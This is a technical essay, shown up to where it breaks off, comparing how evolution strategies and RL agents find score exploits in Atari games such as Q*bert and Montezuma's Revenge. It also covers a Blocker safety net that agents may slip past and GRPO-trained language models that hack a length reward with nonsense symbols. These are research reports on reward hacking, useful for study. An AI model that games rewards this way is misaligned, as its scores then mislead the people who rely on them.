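| IMPALA, deep network trained on many games | 10,717 | *IMPALA* |
| IMPALA, shallow network | 18,901 | *IMPALA* |
| IMPALA, deep network | 351,200 | *IMPALA* |
| Rainbow-IQN | 18,736 | *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* |

A first-level round is worth 3,625 points, so even DQN must have completed about three pyramids in an average game. RL agents therefore regularly reached the point where the endless round can begin, while most evolved players in other experiments never did.

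Ten of the twelve rows for trained agents show scores of 26,646 points or lower, and the other two show scores above 350,000. One of the two high-scoring agents is closely related to QR-DQN-0 and the other to the shallow IMPALA network, both of which scored in the lower group.

### The difference between QR-DQN-0 and QR-DQN-1

DQN estimates the average total of future rewards for each action, while C51 and QR-DQN estimate how the possible totals are distributed. C51 uses a fixed list of totals and learns how likely each one is. QR-DQN gives 200 totals a probability of 1/200 each and learns what the totals are. If an action usually leads to a small reward and occasionally to a huge one, a few of the 200 totals should end up far above the rest.

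Each of the 200 numbers is a quantile, a value that a given share τ of the outcomes should fall below. To learn it, the agent compares its estimate with a target, which consists of the reward it has just received plus its own discounted estimate of what will follow. With u for the target minus the estimate, the penalty in QR-DQN-0 is

$$\rho_\tau(u) = \begin{cases} \tau\,u & \text{if } u \ge 0,\\ (1-\tau)\,|u| & \text{if } u < 0. \end{cases}$$

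For τ = 0.9, an estimate that is 2 too low has a loss of 1.8, and one that is 2 too high has a loss of only 0.2. The average loss is therefore lowest when nine outcomes in ten fall below the estimate.

This penalty has a sharp corner at zero. However small the error, the push on the estimate has the same strength, and Dabney and colleagues suspected that this could hurt the training of a neural network. QR-DQN-1 rounds off the corner by replacing |u| with

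$$L(u) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2}u^2 & \text{if } |u| \le 1,\\ |u| - \tfrac{1}{2} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

An error of 0.1 now changes the estimate a tenth as much as before, while an error of 5 changes it as much as it did before. Both versions then choose the action with the highest average over the 200 numbers.

This change affects how the agent handles small errors, but a sudden stream of unexpected points produces large errors, so the change would not obviously lead an agent to a bug.

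The two versions also performed about equally well overall. On a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human tester is 100 per cent, QR-DQN-1 had a median of 211 per cent and a mean of 915 per cent over the 57 games, compared with 199 and 881 per cent for QR-DQN-0. QR-DQN-1 scored about 4,300 per cent in Q\*bert. If it had scored the same as QR-DQN-0 in that game, its mean would have been about 843 per cent, lower than QR-DQN-0's.

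### The second training of QR-DQN-1

Rowland and colleagues used the same game settings as the 2017 experiment, and all four of the original researchers took part. QR-DQN-1's best score in Q\*bert was 17,573.5, about a thirty-third of the earlier result. Scores in other games changed much less. Among the games with positive scores, the next-largest fall was in Solaris, from 6,740 to 2,615.

So the high score depended on the training run. The Freiburg group saw the same thing with canonical ES, which found the bug in one of three runs.

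Dabney and colleagues tested their agents in a way that made a rare success more likely to show up. After every million frames of training, up to 200 million, they paused learning and let the agent play for 500,000 frames, or about 2.3 hours. They reported the best of the roughly 200 average scores, so an agent that used a bug briefly during training and then stopped would still have the high score in the table. The Freiburg group instead tested the final network from each run.

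The best average may also come from very few games. If each game could last 30 minutes, the usual limit at the time, 500,000 frames would cover fewer than five full-length games.

Rainbow-IQN was tested more strictly. Its score is the mean of 100 consecutive games during training and wasn't picked from its best moment. Sticky actions, which took effect a quarter of the time, made exact timing hard, and the games had practically no time limit. Its average in Q\*bert rose from 14,810 points after 50 million frames to 18,736 after 200 million, with no jump. But this was a single run, so it can't show that sticky actions prevent the exploit.

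### Bug, Coily or long play

Dabney and colleagues do not describe how QR-DQN-1 earned its points in Q\*bert, and no description of its play seems to have appeared since. The same is true of the deep IMPALA network. Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared ES and RL players by eye and noticed significant differences, but this general remark doesn't show how a particular agent played Q\*bert.

The score still gives some clues if QR-DQN-1 played under a 30-minute limit. In that case it averaged at least 318 points a second.

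| Explanation | What 572,510 points would take |
|---|---|
| Ordinary play | 158 first-level rounds, one every 11 seconds |
| Jumping off the pyramid with Coily | 1,145 Coilys, one every 1.6 seconds |
| The endless round | About 16 minutes at the Freiburg network's rate |

The Coily trick cannot be the main source, because each new Coily has to hatch at the bottom of the pyramid and climb up to Q\*bert, which takes far longer than 1.6 seconds.

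An average of 572,510 looks difficult to reach through ordinary play. The Freiburg network took about 20 seconds to finish its first pyramid, although it lost three lives on the way. An agent that wasted no time could be quicker, and bonus points for enemies would reduce the number of rounds it needs. But later levels usually take more hops. On the second, every cube needs two landings, and from the third on, landing on a finished cube changes it again. The endless round seems the best explanation for the score. The agent could reach that average if, for example, it triggered the endless round early in about half of its games.

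For the deep IMPALA network, the same calculation gives 97 rounds in 30 minutes, or one every 19 seconds. A very good player might manage that without any exploit.

The weak point in this reasoning is that Dabney and colleagues don't state a time limit. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports that a mistake with the time limit led to wrong scores in the original C51 paper, until its three authors, who also worked on QR-DQN, added a correction. It also describes a well-known score of 2,311,815 in Atlantis as almost certainly wrong, since nobody could earn so much in 30 minutes. If QR-DQN-1 had more time than that, ordinary play is a more plausible explanation for its score.

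The human record, reached through ordinary play, stood at 2,400,000 points in July 2019. This is more than four times the score of QR-DQN-1 and equal to about 660 first-level rounds. Record games take several hours. A score in the hundreds of thousands therefore does not prove that a player used a bug, unless the player earned it too quickly.

The gap between the two groups of scores could also have arisen without a bug. Q\*bert's fifth level repeats, so an agent that learns to survive it may be able to keep playing for a very long time, while a slightly weaker agent dies after a few rounds. Something similar happened in Asteroids, where Rainbow-IQN was still alive after 100 hours of play in all five training runs, while Rainbow, a closely related agent, failed in all five. The paper mentions no bug in that game.

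Ziyu Wang, who told Machado and colleagues in 2017 that a well-timed player could exploit a bug in Q\*bert, may well have seen an RL agent do it. He was an RL researcher and had led the work on the dueling network in the table above.

The endless round is the most likely source of the 572,510 points, but only a recording or a log of the rewards could show whether it was. In ordinary play, a log would show 21 small rewards for cubes between completion bonuses, whereas in the endless round it would show the bonus continuing indefinitely.

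### Dying on purpose and collecting the same bonus

There is no such doubt about some other games, where researchers did watch their RL agents. In Road Runner, the player is a bird that collects birdseed while a coyote chases it. *Trial without Error* (2017) describes an exploit that RL agents were already known to discover. If the agent dies at a precise time, it gets to repeat part of the first level. It scores more there than on the second level, which takes a long time to master. Going by this description, the game works as designed, so the exploit is a scoring loop that doesn't involve a bug.

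The study used the game to test a safety method in which a second network, the Blocker, vetoes disastrous actions. The researchers defined any death on the first level as a disaster, so a perfect Blocker would stop the exploit. But the Blocker had learned from examples and could fail to recognise an unfamiliar way of dying. An agent that tries random actions may find one and use it in a new version of the exploit.

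*Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* reports smaller loops in five games. In Bank Heist, the bonuses reappear whenever the player changes level. The agent discovered this early and spent the rest of its training collecting the same bonus over and over, which earned it a poor score. The paper describes very similar behaviour in Elevator Action, Kangaroo, Krull and Tutankham.

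In 2014, Hausknecht and colleagues saw evolved players score without end in three games, including Krull and Elevator Action. It is unclear whether the RL agents used the same loops. In Krull, Rainbow-IQN scored less, averaging about 9,400 points with no time limit, while the better evolved players had passed 20,000 in 14 minutes. In Elevator Action, Rainbow-IQN went from zero points after 50 million frames to 77,010 after 200 million. The best evolved player scored 32,460, but had much less time per game.

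This overlap is the clearest evidence that RL and evolution learn similar behaviors. Both are liable to get stuck in a loop that is easy to enter and gives immediate reward. The Q\*bert bug is harder to reach, so the overlap doesn't show that both would find it equally often.

### Faults that gave the agents nothing

Other faults in the same software spoiled training runs or scores without earning the agent any points. These faults aren't exploits, although they can look like exploits in a table of results.

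In Battle Zone, a tank game, the emulator regularly got stuck, and the game then never ended or gave another point, even after more than 20 hours of random actions. The same thing occasionally happened in Yars' Revenge. One such game was enough to ruin a training run. The researchers discovered the problem by chance and suspect that other games have it too. They solved it by ending any game that had gone five minutes without a reward. A similar fault in Battlezone had led an AtariAge member to suspect the emulator in the Q\*bert case.

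An intended rule in Breakout and many other games has a similar effect. The player has to press a particular button to start, or to continue after losing a life. An agent that hasn't learned this can stand still for a long time, filling its memory of past play with useless examples.

The misread score counter that turns a million points into a large penalty also affects Montezuma's Revenge, but no agent before Go-Explore had scored high enough in that game to trigger the bug. *First return, then explore* describes how the Go-Explore team fixed the software, after which the agent scored well above the human record of 1.2 million.

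The same team found a fault in ALE that could leave an agent stuck after an otherwise successful exploit. Losing a life carries no penalty in Montezuma's Revenge, so one version of Go-Explore learned to sacrifice lives to get past dangers or to return quickly to the entrance of a room. But in ALE, unlike in the original game, a player on the last life can't move on to the next level, and the agent often reached the treasure room at the end of a level with no lives to spare. For this version, the team ended every game at the first death, so the agent no longer gained anything by sacrificing lives.

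### Three ways to repeat points in Montezuma's Revenge

Montezuma's Revenge has several ways to collect the same points again, and *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* treats three of them in three different ways.

The first involves a key in the opening room that reappears some time after the player takes it. Salimans, who had also led OpenAI's work on evolution strategies, and Chen documented this in 2018 in work on learning from demonstrations. Some of the best policies in the 2026 study finish some levels faster by walking back and forth between the first room and the one next to it until the key reappears, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. The researchers allowed this. They regard the returning key as a feature of the game, since some levels can't be completed without using it several times.

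The second exploit is in the treasure room, where a player can repeat a specific sequence of actions to stay in the room and collect 1,000 points at a time for as long as the game lasts. This exploit was well known, and the researchers kept it out of their results by having their software discard any test game with 30 rewards in a row of exactly 1,000 points.

The third bug is the skull-room bug. Jumping from a rope turns a key into points, and the key then returns, so the player can repeat this forever. The researchers blocked this bug during the search itself.

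### How the tree search fell into the loop

The search that found this bug has no neural network that plays the game. It works with 128 saved games, called particles, in four groups of 32, and repeats the following steps:

1. Each particle plays on for a short, random number of steps. It picks one joystick action at random and mostly sticks to it, with occasional other actions in between.
2. A particle that loses a life counts as dead. One that gains points stops at once, so that it can't die before the software has saved its position.
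3. In each group, the software looks for the living particle with the highest score. If several are level, it prefers the one in the least familiar situation. To measure familiarity, it trains a network on the screens visited so far and checks how large the network's prediction error is.
4. The dead particles restart from a copy of the winner's position.
5. After several rounds of this, every particle in the group moves to the winner's position. A group whose best score is below the best of all groups moves there too.

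This ranking always puts score before novelty, so a particle that repeats the key trick overtakes all those exploring new rooms. The other particles then copy it, first in its own group and then in the other three. The rule is sensible in most of the game, because points are rare and usually mean progress. But one level had an endless supply of points, so the ranking kept the search there.

This method selects positions in the game and discards the actions that led to them. An evolution strategy instead changes a network's weights and tests each version in a game, while an ordinary RL agent learns a policy from rewards. Like the Uber genetic algorithm, the method copies winners, but each winner is a saved game. The researchers use RL only afterwards, to train a network to reproduce the best routes. The network starts close to the end of a route and, as it improves, from earlier and earlier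 points.

To block the bug, the researchers wrote a detector that runs whenever a particle gains points. It first compares a 20-by-20-pixel patch of the screen with stored pictures of the skull room from different levels. If they match, it checks the last four frames for the burst of movement next to the rope that marks the jump. If it finds one, it marks the particle as dead. The particle can then no longer win, and a copy of a winner that didn't use the bug soon replaces it.

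With the detector in place, the search found routes that averaged 98,249 points over 100 runs, and the networks trained on them averaged 196,312. The detector recognises only one trick in one room. The researchers could write it only because they had seen the trick, and from the scores alone the loop would have looked like excellent exploration.

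## Features of the methods that help or hinder exploits

The tree search got stuck in Montezuma's Revenge because it always ranked score above novelty, and a different number of processors would not have changed that. In Q\*bert, the method can also matter independently of its budget. An evolution strategy and an RL agent could play the same number of frames and still differ in whether they keep an exploit, because they turn points into weight changes differently.

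The two Q\*bert exploits also differ in what they require and how they score, so a feature that discourages one may not affect the other. Jumping off the pyramid with Coily earns 500 points each time, soon after the jump. The endless round earns about 600 points a second, but it first requires a finished pyramid and a rare arrangement of Coily and Q\*bert.

### Reward clipping

Scores vary so much between games that most RL agents rescale them. According to Machado and colleagues, some agents divide every reward by the size of the first one they receive. DQN keeps only the sign, so any gain counts as 1 and any loss as −1. The Freiburg search used the full scores.

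Under DQN's rule, luring Coily off the pyramid earns no more reward than recolouring one cube. The rule's effect on the endless round depends on how the game awards the bonus. The score in the Freiburg video kept rising, which suggests many small awards. For illustration, the table assumes 100 points per award.

| Event | Points | Total after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Recolouring a cube | 25 | 1 |
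| Luring Coily off the pyramid | 500 | 1 |
| Completion bonus | 3,100 | 31 |
| Whole first-level round | 3,625 | 52 |
| Endless round for 28 minutes | 980,000 | 9,800 |

Seven Coilys are worth nearly as much as a round with full scores, but it takes 52 to match a round with clipping. Each one also takes several seconds of waiting, so clipping leaves little incentive to repeat the jump-off loop. The endless round keeps most of its value, falling from 270 ordinary rounds with full scores to 188 with clipping. Even if the game awarded each bonus as a single 3,100-point reward, the exploit would still be worth 14 rounds after clipping. QR-DQN-0, which had the best ordinary RL score, averaged about seven rounds.

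Reward clipping does little to prevent an exploit that earns many small rewards. Even if QR-DQN-1 kept the reward clipping of DQN, on which it is based, clipping would not have stopped it from reaching 572,510 points through the endless round.

Clipping would also affect an evolution strategy, even one that uses only the order of the scores, because it can change that order. Suppose one candidate finishes a pyramid, while another recolours ten cubes and lures eight Coilys to their deaths. The second candidate is ahead on full scores, by 4,250 points to 3,625, but behind on clipped totals, by 18 to 52.

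### Discounting

DQN gives distant rewards less weight by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ of 0.99 for every decision in between. At the Freiburg network's 15 decisions a second, a reward loses half its weight in 4.6 seconds and 95 per cent in 20 seconds. A steady reward r at every decision has the total value

$$r + \gamma r + \gamma^2 r + \dots = \frac{r}{1-\gamma} = 100\,r .$$

An endless stream of points therefore has the same value to the agent as 100 decisions' worth of undiscounted points, or 6.7 seconds of play.

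The endless round gave about 40 points per decision, or nearly a million points over 28 minutes, but with a discount factor of 0.99 it is worth only 4,000. If the game awards the ordinary bonus at the same speed, finishing the round normally is worth about 2,300, with some 2,160 from the bonus and the rest from the start of the next round. With this discounting, the exploit is less than twice as good as ordinary play, and it would lose its advantage if setting it up took about four seconds longer than finishing normally.

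An evolution strategy that adds up the reward from the whole game has no discounting horizon. OpenAI listed this among the method's advantages. Machado and colleagues note that RL agents generally play better when trained with discounting, although researchers then judge them on the undiscounted score. In Q\*bert, an agent trained with discounting still has an incentive to use the bug, but a huge difference in score becomes a small difference in discounted return.

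The jump-off loop is different because its reward comes quickly. If the jump loses a life, the main penalty is that the game ends sooner, and that end may still be minutes away. Discounting reduces the penalty to almost nothing, so in this case it could encourage the exploit.

### Ending a training episode at a lost life

DQN's original training procedure ended an episode whenever the player lost a life, though its test games ran to the end. Machado and colleagues recommended ending episodes only when the game is over, partly because an earlier study had found that ending them at each lost life can make agents play worse.

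The effect of the life rule depends on whether jumping off the pyramid with Coily costs a life, which the Freiburg group and the AtariAge players disagree on. If it does, as the Freiburg preprint had it, the rule hides most of the gain. The episode ends when the life is lost, so the agent gets credit for one Coily at most, and nothing it earns with the next life counts in favour of the jump. Even the points for that Coily might arrive too late to count, because he dies after Q\*bert has left the pyramid. If the jump costs no life, as the players say, the rule never comes into effect, and the agent can learn the loop like any other source of points.

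The endless round gives points while Q\*bert is alive, so an agent can still collect them under the life rule. The rule could make the bug harder to reach, though. The Freiburg network lost three lives before finishing its pyramid, and an agent trained under the rule would learn to avoid such deaths. This matters only if the deaths helped bring Coily into position, which nobody has established.

### Noise in the weights and noise in the actions

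RL agents usually explore by adding noise to their actions, while evolution strategies add noise to the weights. A Freiburg candidate keeps the same weights for a whole game, so it can repeat an exact sequence of actions from the same start. Action noise makes a long, exact sequence hard to repeat. The DQN agent in Machado and colleagues' experiments still chose a random action in 1 per cent of its decisions late in training. At 15 decisions a second, only about 5 per cent of games would pass 20 seconds without a random action, and the endless round in the video began at roughly that point. Many of these actions would do no harm, but one at the wrong moment could send Q\*bert off the edge or change Coily's path.

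An evolution strategy can keep such a sequence more easily because it scores whole games. The search shifts towards the weights that produced the entire game, including moves that looked pointless or cost a life. DQN has to learn the sequence backwards, because its target for each action is the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for the next screen. High estimates therefore spread from the endless round to the hop that triggered it, and only later to the hops before that.

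DQN has its own advantage, because once its network gives a high value to the screens just before the bug, it can steer towards similar screens in games that began differently. An evolution strategy can't do this, since it learns only from the final score.

There is some evidence that noise in the weights leads to stranger behaviour. When OpenAI trained simulated humanoids to walk, its evolution strategy produced gaits such as walking sideways or backwards. The researchers never saw these gaits with TRPO, an RL method common in robot simulations. A method that tries more unusual behaviour has more chances to find an exploit, although these gaits were not exploits themselves.

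Shorter exploits are probably also easier to find. An agent that keeps trying random actions should quickly find an exploit that takes a single unusual action. The jump off the pyramid comes close to this, because it takes only one hop once Coily is next to Q\*bert. The endless round first requires suitable play across a whole pyramid.

### Sticky actions

A memorised sequence of moves can trigger a timing-dependent bug despite no-op starts, but sticky actions add randomness throughout the game. At every frame, the emulator has a 25 per cent chance of repeating the previous action instead of carrying out the new one.

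The delays are short. Three-quarters of new actions take effect at once, and 19 per cent are one frame (a sixtieth of a second) late. With four frames per decision, the emulator ignores only 0.4 per cent of new actions. But a long sequence of actions will probably include at least one delay. If a memorised route over the pyramid contains 20 changes of joystick input, the chance that all of them take effect on time is 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent.

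When Machado and colleagues turned on sticky actions, the average score of the Brute, their memorising algorithm, fell from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders and from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix. DQN's scores hardly changed.

They chose this form of disturbance partly with Q\*bert in mind, since the player can lose a life there through one wrong move. Suppose the agent is hopping towards the edge and needs to stop. With sticky actions, it can release the joystick before Q\*bert lands, and the old action will very probably have ended by then. If every action instead arrived after a random delay, the old one would continue through the delay and might carry Q\*bert off the pyramid.

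Sticky actions should hurt the endless round more than the jump. FujiSkunk said his version of the jump works every time if Q\*bert leaves as Coily lands, and a player who watches Coily can adjust to a delay of a frame or two. The endless round depends on how far Coily is through a move when the last cube changes colour. If the memory-overwrite theory is right, the window covers about half of each move, so a network that responded to Coily's position could still hit it, but one that had only memorised its route would mostly miss.

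Chrabaszcz and colleagues tested their Q\*bert network only with no-op starts. Machado and colleagues published Q\*bert scores with sticky actions, but these do not show whether the exploit still works with them, because there is no sign that their agents had learned it. DQN averaged 9,876 points over five training runs, and Sarsa(λ), an older RL algorithm that used hand-designed image features, averaged 6,993 over 24 runs.

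These games stopped after five minutes, but an agent that reached the endless round within the first minute could still earn about 144,000 points. Scores vary too little between runs for any run to have done this in as many as one game in ten. But ordinary DQN agents scored in the same range without sticky actions, so the low scores don't show that sticky actions prevented the exploit. A direct test would be to run the Freiburg network with sticky actions on.

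### Why evolution strategies might avoid fragile exploits

Whole-game scores and deterministic candidates should help evolution strategies keep the Q\*bert bug, but there is a serious argument for the opposite view. In *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) start from the fact that OpenAI ES maximises the average score of a population of slightly altered networks. If an exploit works only with very precise weights, most of these networks will miss it, and the search should prefer a strategy that still works when the weights change slightly.

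"ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator" first used artificial problems with two parameters to show that an evolution strategy seeks a high average score across a cloud of parameter settings, rather than a high score at a single point. In one problem, the score rises along a path that gets narrower. Ordinary gradient ascent, which follows the slope at a single point, reached the end. An evolution strategy with a large step size σ stopped early, because further on too much of its cloud would have fallen off the path. In another problem, a ring of high scores surrounded a small hole where the score was zero. With a large σ, the evolution strategy centred its cloud in the hole, because the cloud's average score was highest there.

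They then trained networks with about 167,000 weights to control a simulated humanoid, using OpenAI ES, a genetic algorithm and TRPO. They selected ten networks per method with similar scores, made 1,000 altered copies of each, and compared the median copy with the original. The OpenAI ES networks kept significantly more of their performance than those from the other two methods. The genetic algorithm's networks were the most fragile, even when the changes were the same size as its own mutations.

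The argument is weaker for an exploit worth a million points. Suppose a share q of the cloud triggers the Q\*bert bug and scores 981,000, while the rest score 2,100. The average is

$$2{,}100 + 978{,}900\,q .$$

This average exceeds 16,675, the best ordinary score in the Freiburg comparison, once q passes 1.5 per cent, so an exploit that fails in 98 per cent of the cloud would still win on average score. Ranking removes this advantage by counting a million points only as first place, which restores much of the pressure towards reliable strategies.

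Canonical ES brings back some of the risk because it updates using only the top 50 candidates. If 50 candidates trigger the bug, they take all 50 places, however badly the other 748 play. OpenAI ES uses all the ranks, so the low-scoring candidates would counteract the exploit's influence on the update. Canonical ES should therefore tolerate fragile exploits better than the version that Lehman and colleagues studied. Canonical ES was also the version that found the bug at Freiburg, but with three runs per method, that could easily be luck.

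### Changed weights and changed starts

A network can be robust to changes in its weights and still depend on when the game begins. Lehman and colleagues left open whether robustness to weight changes also makes a network robust to different starting conditions. Chrabaszcz and colleagues took up this question and reported that, in some games, even their best networks were not robust to starting conditions. In an extreme case, the Q\*bert network reached the bug in only 8 of 30 games.

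The robustness argument could still hold, because the 30 games varied the start and kept the weights fixed. Perhaps almost every altered copy of the network would have triggered the bug from the same eight starts. The exploit would then have been robust to changes in the weights, so the search would not have tended to avoid it.

The selection rule could also have allowed this dependence on the start to persist. Each candidate plays one game from a random start. If every one of the 798 candidates could reach the bug from 8 of every 30 starts, about 213 would score near a million in each update, more than four times the number needed to fill the top 50. Candidates that worked from more starts would enter the top 50 more often, so selection would still favor reliability somewhat.

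Chrabaszcz and colleagues do not report how many altered copies of the final network triggered the bug. Someone with the network could find out by adding the training noise to 1,000 copies and playing each from all 31 possible starts. If the same few starts worked for nearly every copy, the exploit would be robust to weight changes and sensitive only to timing. If each start worked for only a few copies, it would be the kind of exploit an evolution strategy ought to avoid.

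### Reward hacking in language models

The most direct comparison of evolution strategies and RL on exploits comes from language models, the networks that generate text for chatbots. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used an evolution strategy to fine-tune such models, or train them further for a particular task. They compared it with GRPO, an RL method that generates a group of answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

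In the relevant experiment, they trained a model with seven billion parameters, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to give shorter answers. The reward was

$$R = -\,\big|\,\text{length of the answer} - \text{length of the shortest correct answer}\,\big| .$$

The researchers trained the models on only two questions. One was 3 + 5, with the answer "8", and the other was whether penguins can fly if all birds can, with the answer "No". The researchers ran each setting four times for 1,000 updates and tested the models on eight other questions. Both methods produced 30 answers per question at each update.

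GRPO can include a penalty for moving away from the original model. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of the model's answers have changed. With no penalty or a very weak one, models trained with GRPO sometimes hacked the reward by giving short answers made of nonsensical symbols. A stronger penalty prevented this. Models trained with the evolution strategy had no penalty and never gave such answers, although their rewards were about as high as those from GRPO.

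Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is Lehman and colleagues' argument about clouds, which applies because a hacked solution rarely has other good solutions around it. The other is that RL adds noise to actions. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and RL makes a random choice at each token, which gives it many chances to hit on a single symbol that earns a high reward. Their evolution strategy always took the most probable token, so its answers varied only because its weights did. They present their wider account of why the methods differ as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

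The experiment is a weak guide to Q\*bert, mainly because its hack earned no more reward than a correct answer, while the Q\*bert exploit earned almost 60 times as much as the best ordinary play. The reward in the experiment depends only on length, so any single character earns full reward for 3 + 5, and a model that answers "8" gains nothing by switching to a nonsense symbol. The test therefore shows whether a method drifts into bad answers when good ones earn the same reward.

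| | Freiburg, Q\*bert | Qiu and colleagues, short answers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Random weights | A trained language model |
| Parameters | 1.7 million | 7 billion |
| Candidates per update | 798 | 30 |
| Use of the scores | Top 50, weighted by rank | All, weighted by distance from the mean |
| One trial | Up to 25,000 decisions in a game | A short answer to each question |

The way a method turns scores into weights could matter a great deal if a rare, very profitable exploit did exist. Qiu and colleagues subtract the mean reward and divide by the standard deviation. If one of 30 candidates earned a million points and the other 29 all earned the same small amount, the winner would get half of the total absolute weight in the update. In the Freiburg search, the top-ranked candidate gets 8.2 per cent. The language-model version might therefore move more strongly towards such an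 exploit than the Atari version did.

There were also few runs, and the paper doesn't report how many GRPO runs hacked the reward. If, for example, one in four did, an evolution strategy with the same tendency would still produce eight runs without hacking about one time in ten. A modest penalty stopped the hacking, so the choice of RL settings mattered as much as the choice between RL and evolution.

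The 2026 ICML version, also titled *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, still lists reduced susceptibility to reward hacking among the method's advantages. In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) dispute a related finding, that evolution strategies leave the rest of the model's behaviour largely intact. They trained a model on four tasks in turn, using either an evolution strategy or GRPO, with no KL penalty. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but the evolution strategy changed the weights about 90 to 100 times as much. When the model was trained on mathematics, the evolution strategy also changed its answers to chemistry questions far more than GRPO did, with a KL divergence of 0.62 compared with 0.01.

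On the first task alone, Hoy and colleagues found slightly less change with the evolution strategy, in line with Qiu and colleagues. The difference appeared on other tasks. Their explanation is that most of the weight change is a random walk in directions that barely affect the task being trained. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) likewise reports that models trained with evolution strategies got worse at an earlier task as training went on, while GRPO models stayed stable. However, its GRPO runs included a KL penalty, which may account for part of the gap.

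None of this directly contradicts the hacking result, because a model can forget some chemistry without learning to cheat, and Hoy and colleagues' four tasks did not include short answers. But it weakens the idea that evolution strategies are safe because they stay close to the original model. The hacking result still seems to rest on the original runs.

Research on the variety of models' answers offers another possible explanation. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a known problem with GRPO, in which the model concentrates its probability on fewer and fewer answers. If one of those answers were a nonsense symbol that earned full reward, the model might have trouble moving away from it. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) treats evolution strategies as a way to increase the number of problems models can solve when given repeated attempts. Greater variety could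 keep a model from settling on a bad answer, but in a game like Q\*bert it could also help a search find a bug.

The argument about clouds of networks doesn't apply to every kind of evolutionary search. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) compared GRPO with a search that keeps a population of written strategies for exploiting simulated institutions. A language model combines and mutates the strategies, and the highest-scoring ones are kept. This search doesn't change any network's weights, so it has no cloud of networks to steer it away from fragile solutions.

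## Whether more computation made exploits more likely

Training methods differ in design and also in how much computation they use. The claim that computation made exploits more likely rests on three premises:

1. Evolution strategies had more computation than the RL agents they competed with.
2. The extra computation caused the search to find the Q\*bert bug.
3. RL agents with the same budget would have found fewer exploits.

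### Frames, network operations and hours

In their paper on the genetic algorithm, Such and colleagues compare how much computation several methods use, with network operations as one measure. A forward pass, in which the network turns a screen into an action, counts as one operation. The figure for DQN makes sense if a backward pass (backpropagation) counts as two.

DQN trained on 200 million frames. At four frames per action, that is 50 million decisions, each requiring one forward pass. DQN also replayed stored experience, learning from each decision about eight times, which took another 400 million forward passes and 400 million backward passes. If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, the total is equivalent to 450 million + 2 × 400 million = 1.25 billion forward passes. OpenAI ES used a billion frames, or 250 million decisions, with one forward pass for each and no backward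 passes. It therefore used five times as many frames as DQN but a fifth as much computation.

The same table lists a billion operations for A3C's billion frames, but the number should be 750 million by the rule that fits DQN. The A3C scores that OpenAI used for comparison came from a shorter run of one day and 320 million frames. That run took 240 million operations by the same rule, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that evolution strategies and A3C needed about the same amount of network computation.

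These counts are rough. They exclude the emulator's work and the extra passes for virtual batch normalisation, and a pass through a small network counts the same as one through a large network. They also seem to omit the forward pass that DQN needs to compute each learning target. Including it would raise DQN's total to about 1.65 billion.

### The budget of the Freiburg run

Chrabaszcz and colleagues don't give the number of frames in their "5 hours" runs, which took 4,000 processor-hours each. OpenAI's 720 processors handled a billion frames in about an hour, which is 386 frames a second each. If the Freiburg processors were equally fast, a full run used

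$$4{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 386 \approx 5.6 \text{ billion frames},$$

or about 1.4 billion network operations.

The true number could be lower, because processors that had finished their games had to wait for the longest one. At this speed, a game that ran to the limit of 25,000 decisions took more than four minutes. The number could also be higher. The group saved its "1 hour" network after two hours or a billion "training frames", a term that Such and colleagues use for the frames on which a network acts, usually one in four. If the Freiburg group meant the same, and reached a billion in exactly two hours, a full run used 20 billion game frames and 5 billion operations. That would require processors more than three times as fast as OpenAI's.

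RL researchers were using large budgets too. *Distributed Prioritized Experience Replay* (Horgan, Quan and colleagues, 2018) introduced Ape-X, a version of DQN in which 360 processor cores play the game while a single graphics processor (GPU) learns from the most surprising experiences. Each core handled only 139 frames a second. At that speed per core, the Freiburg run would have used 2 billion frames.

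The table compares one training run of each method on one game. Figures marked "about" are estimates, and the A3C row is based on an assumed 16 cores, the number Horgan and colleagues list for its four-day run.

| Training run | Game frames | Network operations | Hardware time | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ES | 1 billion | 250 million | 720 core-hours | 1 hour |
| Canonical ES, "5 hours" | about 5.6 billion | about 1.4 billion | 4,000 core-hours | 10 hours |
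| Genetic algorithm, long run | 6 billion | 1.5 billion | about 1,150 core-hours and 96 GPU-hours | 24 hours |
| A3C, one day | 320 million | about 240 million | about 380 core-hours | 1 day |
| DQN | 200 million | 1.25 billion | about 230 GPU-hours | 9.5 days |
| Ape-X | 22.8 billion | about 18 billion | about 45,000 core-hours and 120 GPU-hours | 5 days |

The Freiburg run used about 28 times as many frames as DQN and a similar number of network operations, but took less than a twentieth of the time. It exceeded the one-day A3C run on every measure except elapsed time. Ape-X, which appeared a month after the Freiburg preprint, exceeded the Freiburg run on every measure.

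Hardware time is the least useful measure of computation, because a GPU-hour and a core-hour are very different amounts of arithmetic. Such and colleagues could do the same search in an hour on 720 cores (720 core-hours) or in four hours on one desktop computer with 48 cores and four GPUs (192 core-hours and 16 GPU-hours).

Frames are probably the best measure of computation for finding bugs, since a program can only find one while it is playing. Measured in frames, the first premise is true of DQN and A3C but false of RL in general. Measured in network operations, it is doubtful for DQN.

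### What changed between the two checkpoints

The best evidence that computation mattered comes from the Freiburg run. At the "1 hour" checkpoint, none of the three canonical ES networks used the bug in any of its 30 test games, but at the end one of them did. If the group had stopped all its runs after two hours, it would probably have had no Q\*bert bug to report.

The checkpoint doesn't show when the bug first appeared in the search, because one of the 798 candidates may have triggered it earlier without much effect on the network that the group tested.

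The timing also says little about why longer training helped. Suppose a run is equally likely to find the bug in any hour of training, and has a one in three chance of finding it within ten hours. Its chance of finding it in the first two hours is then

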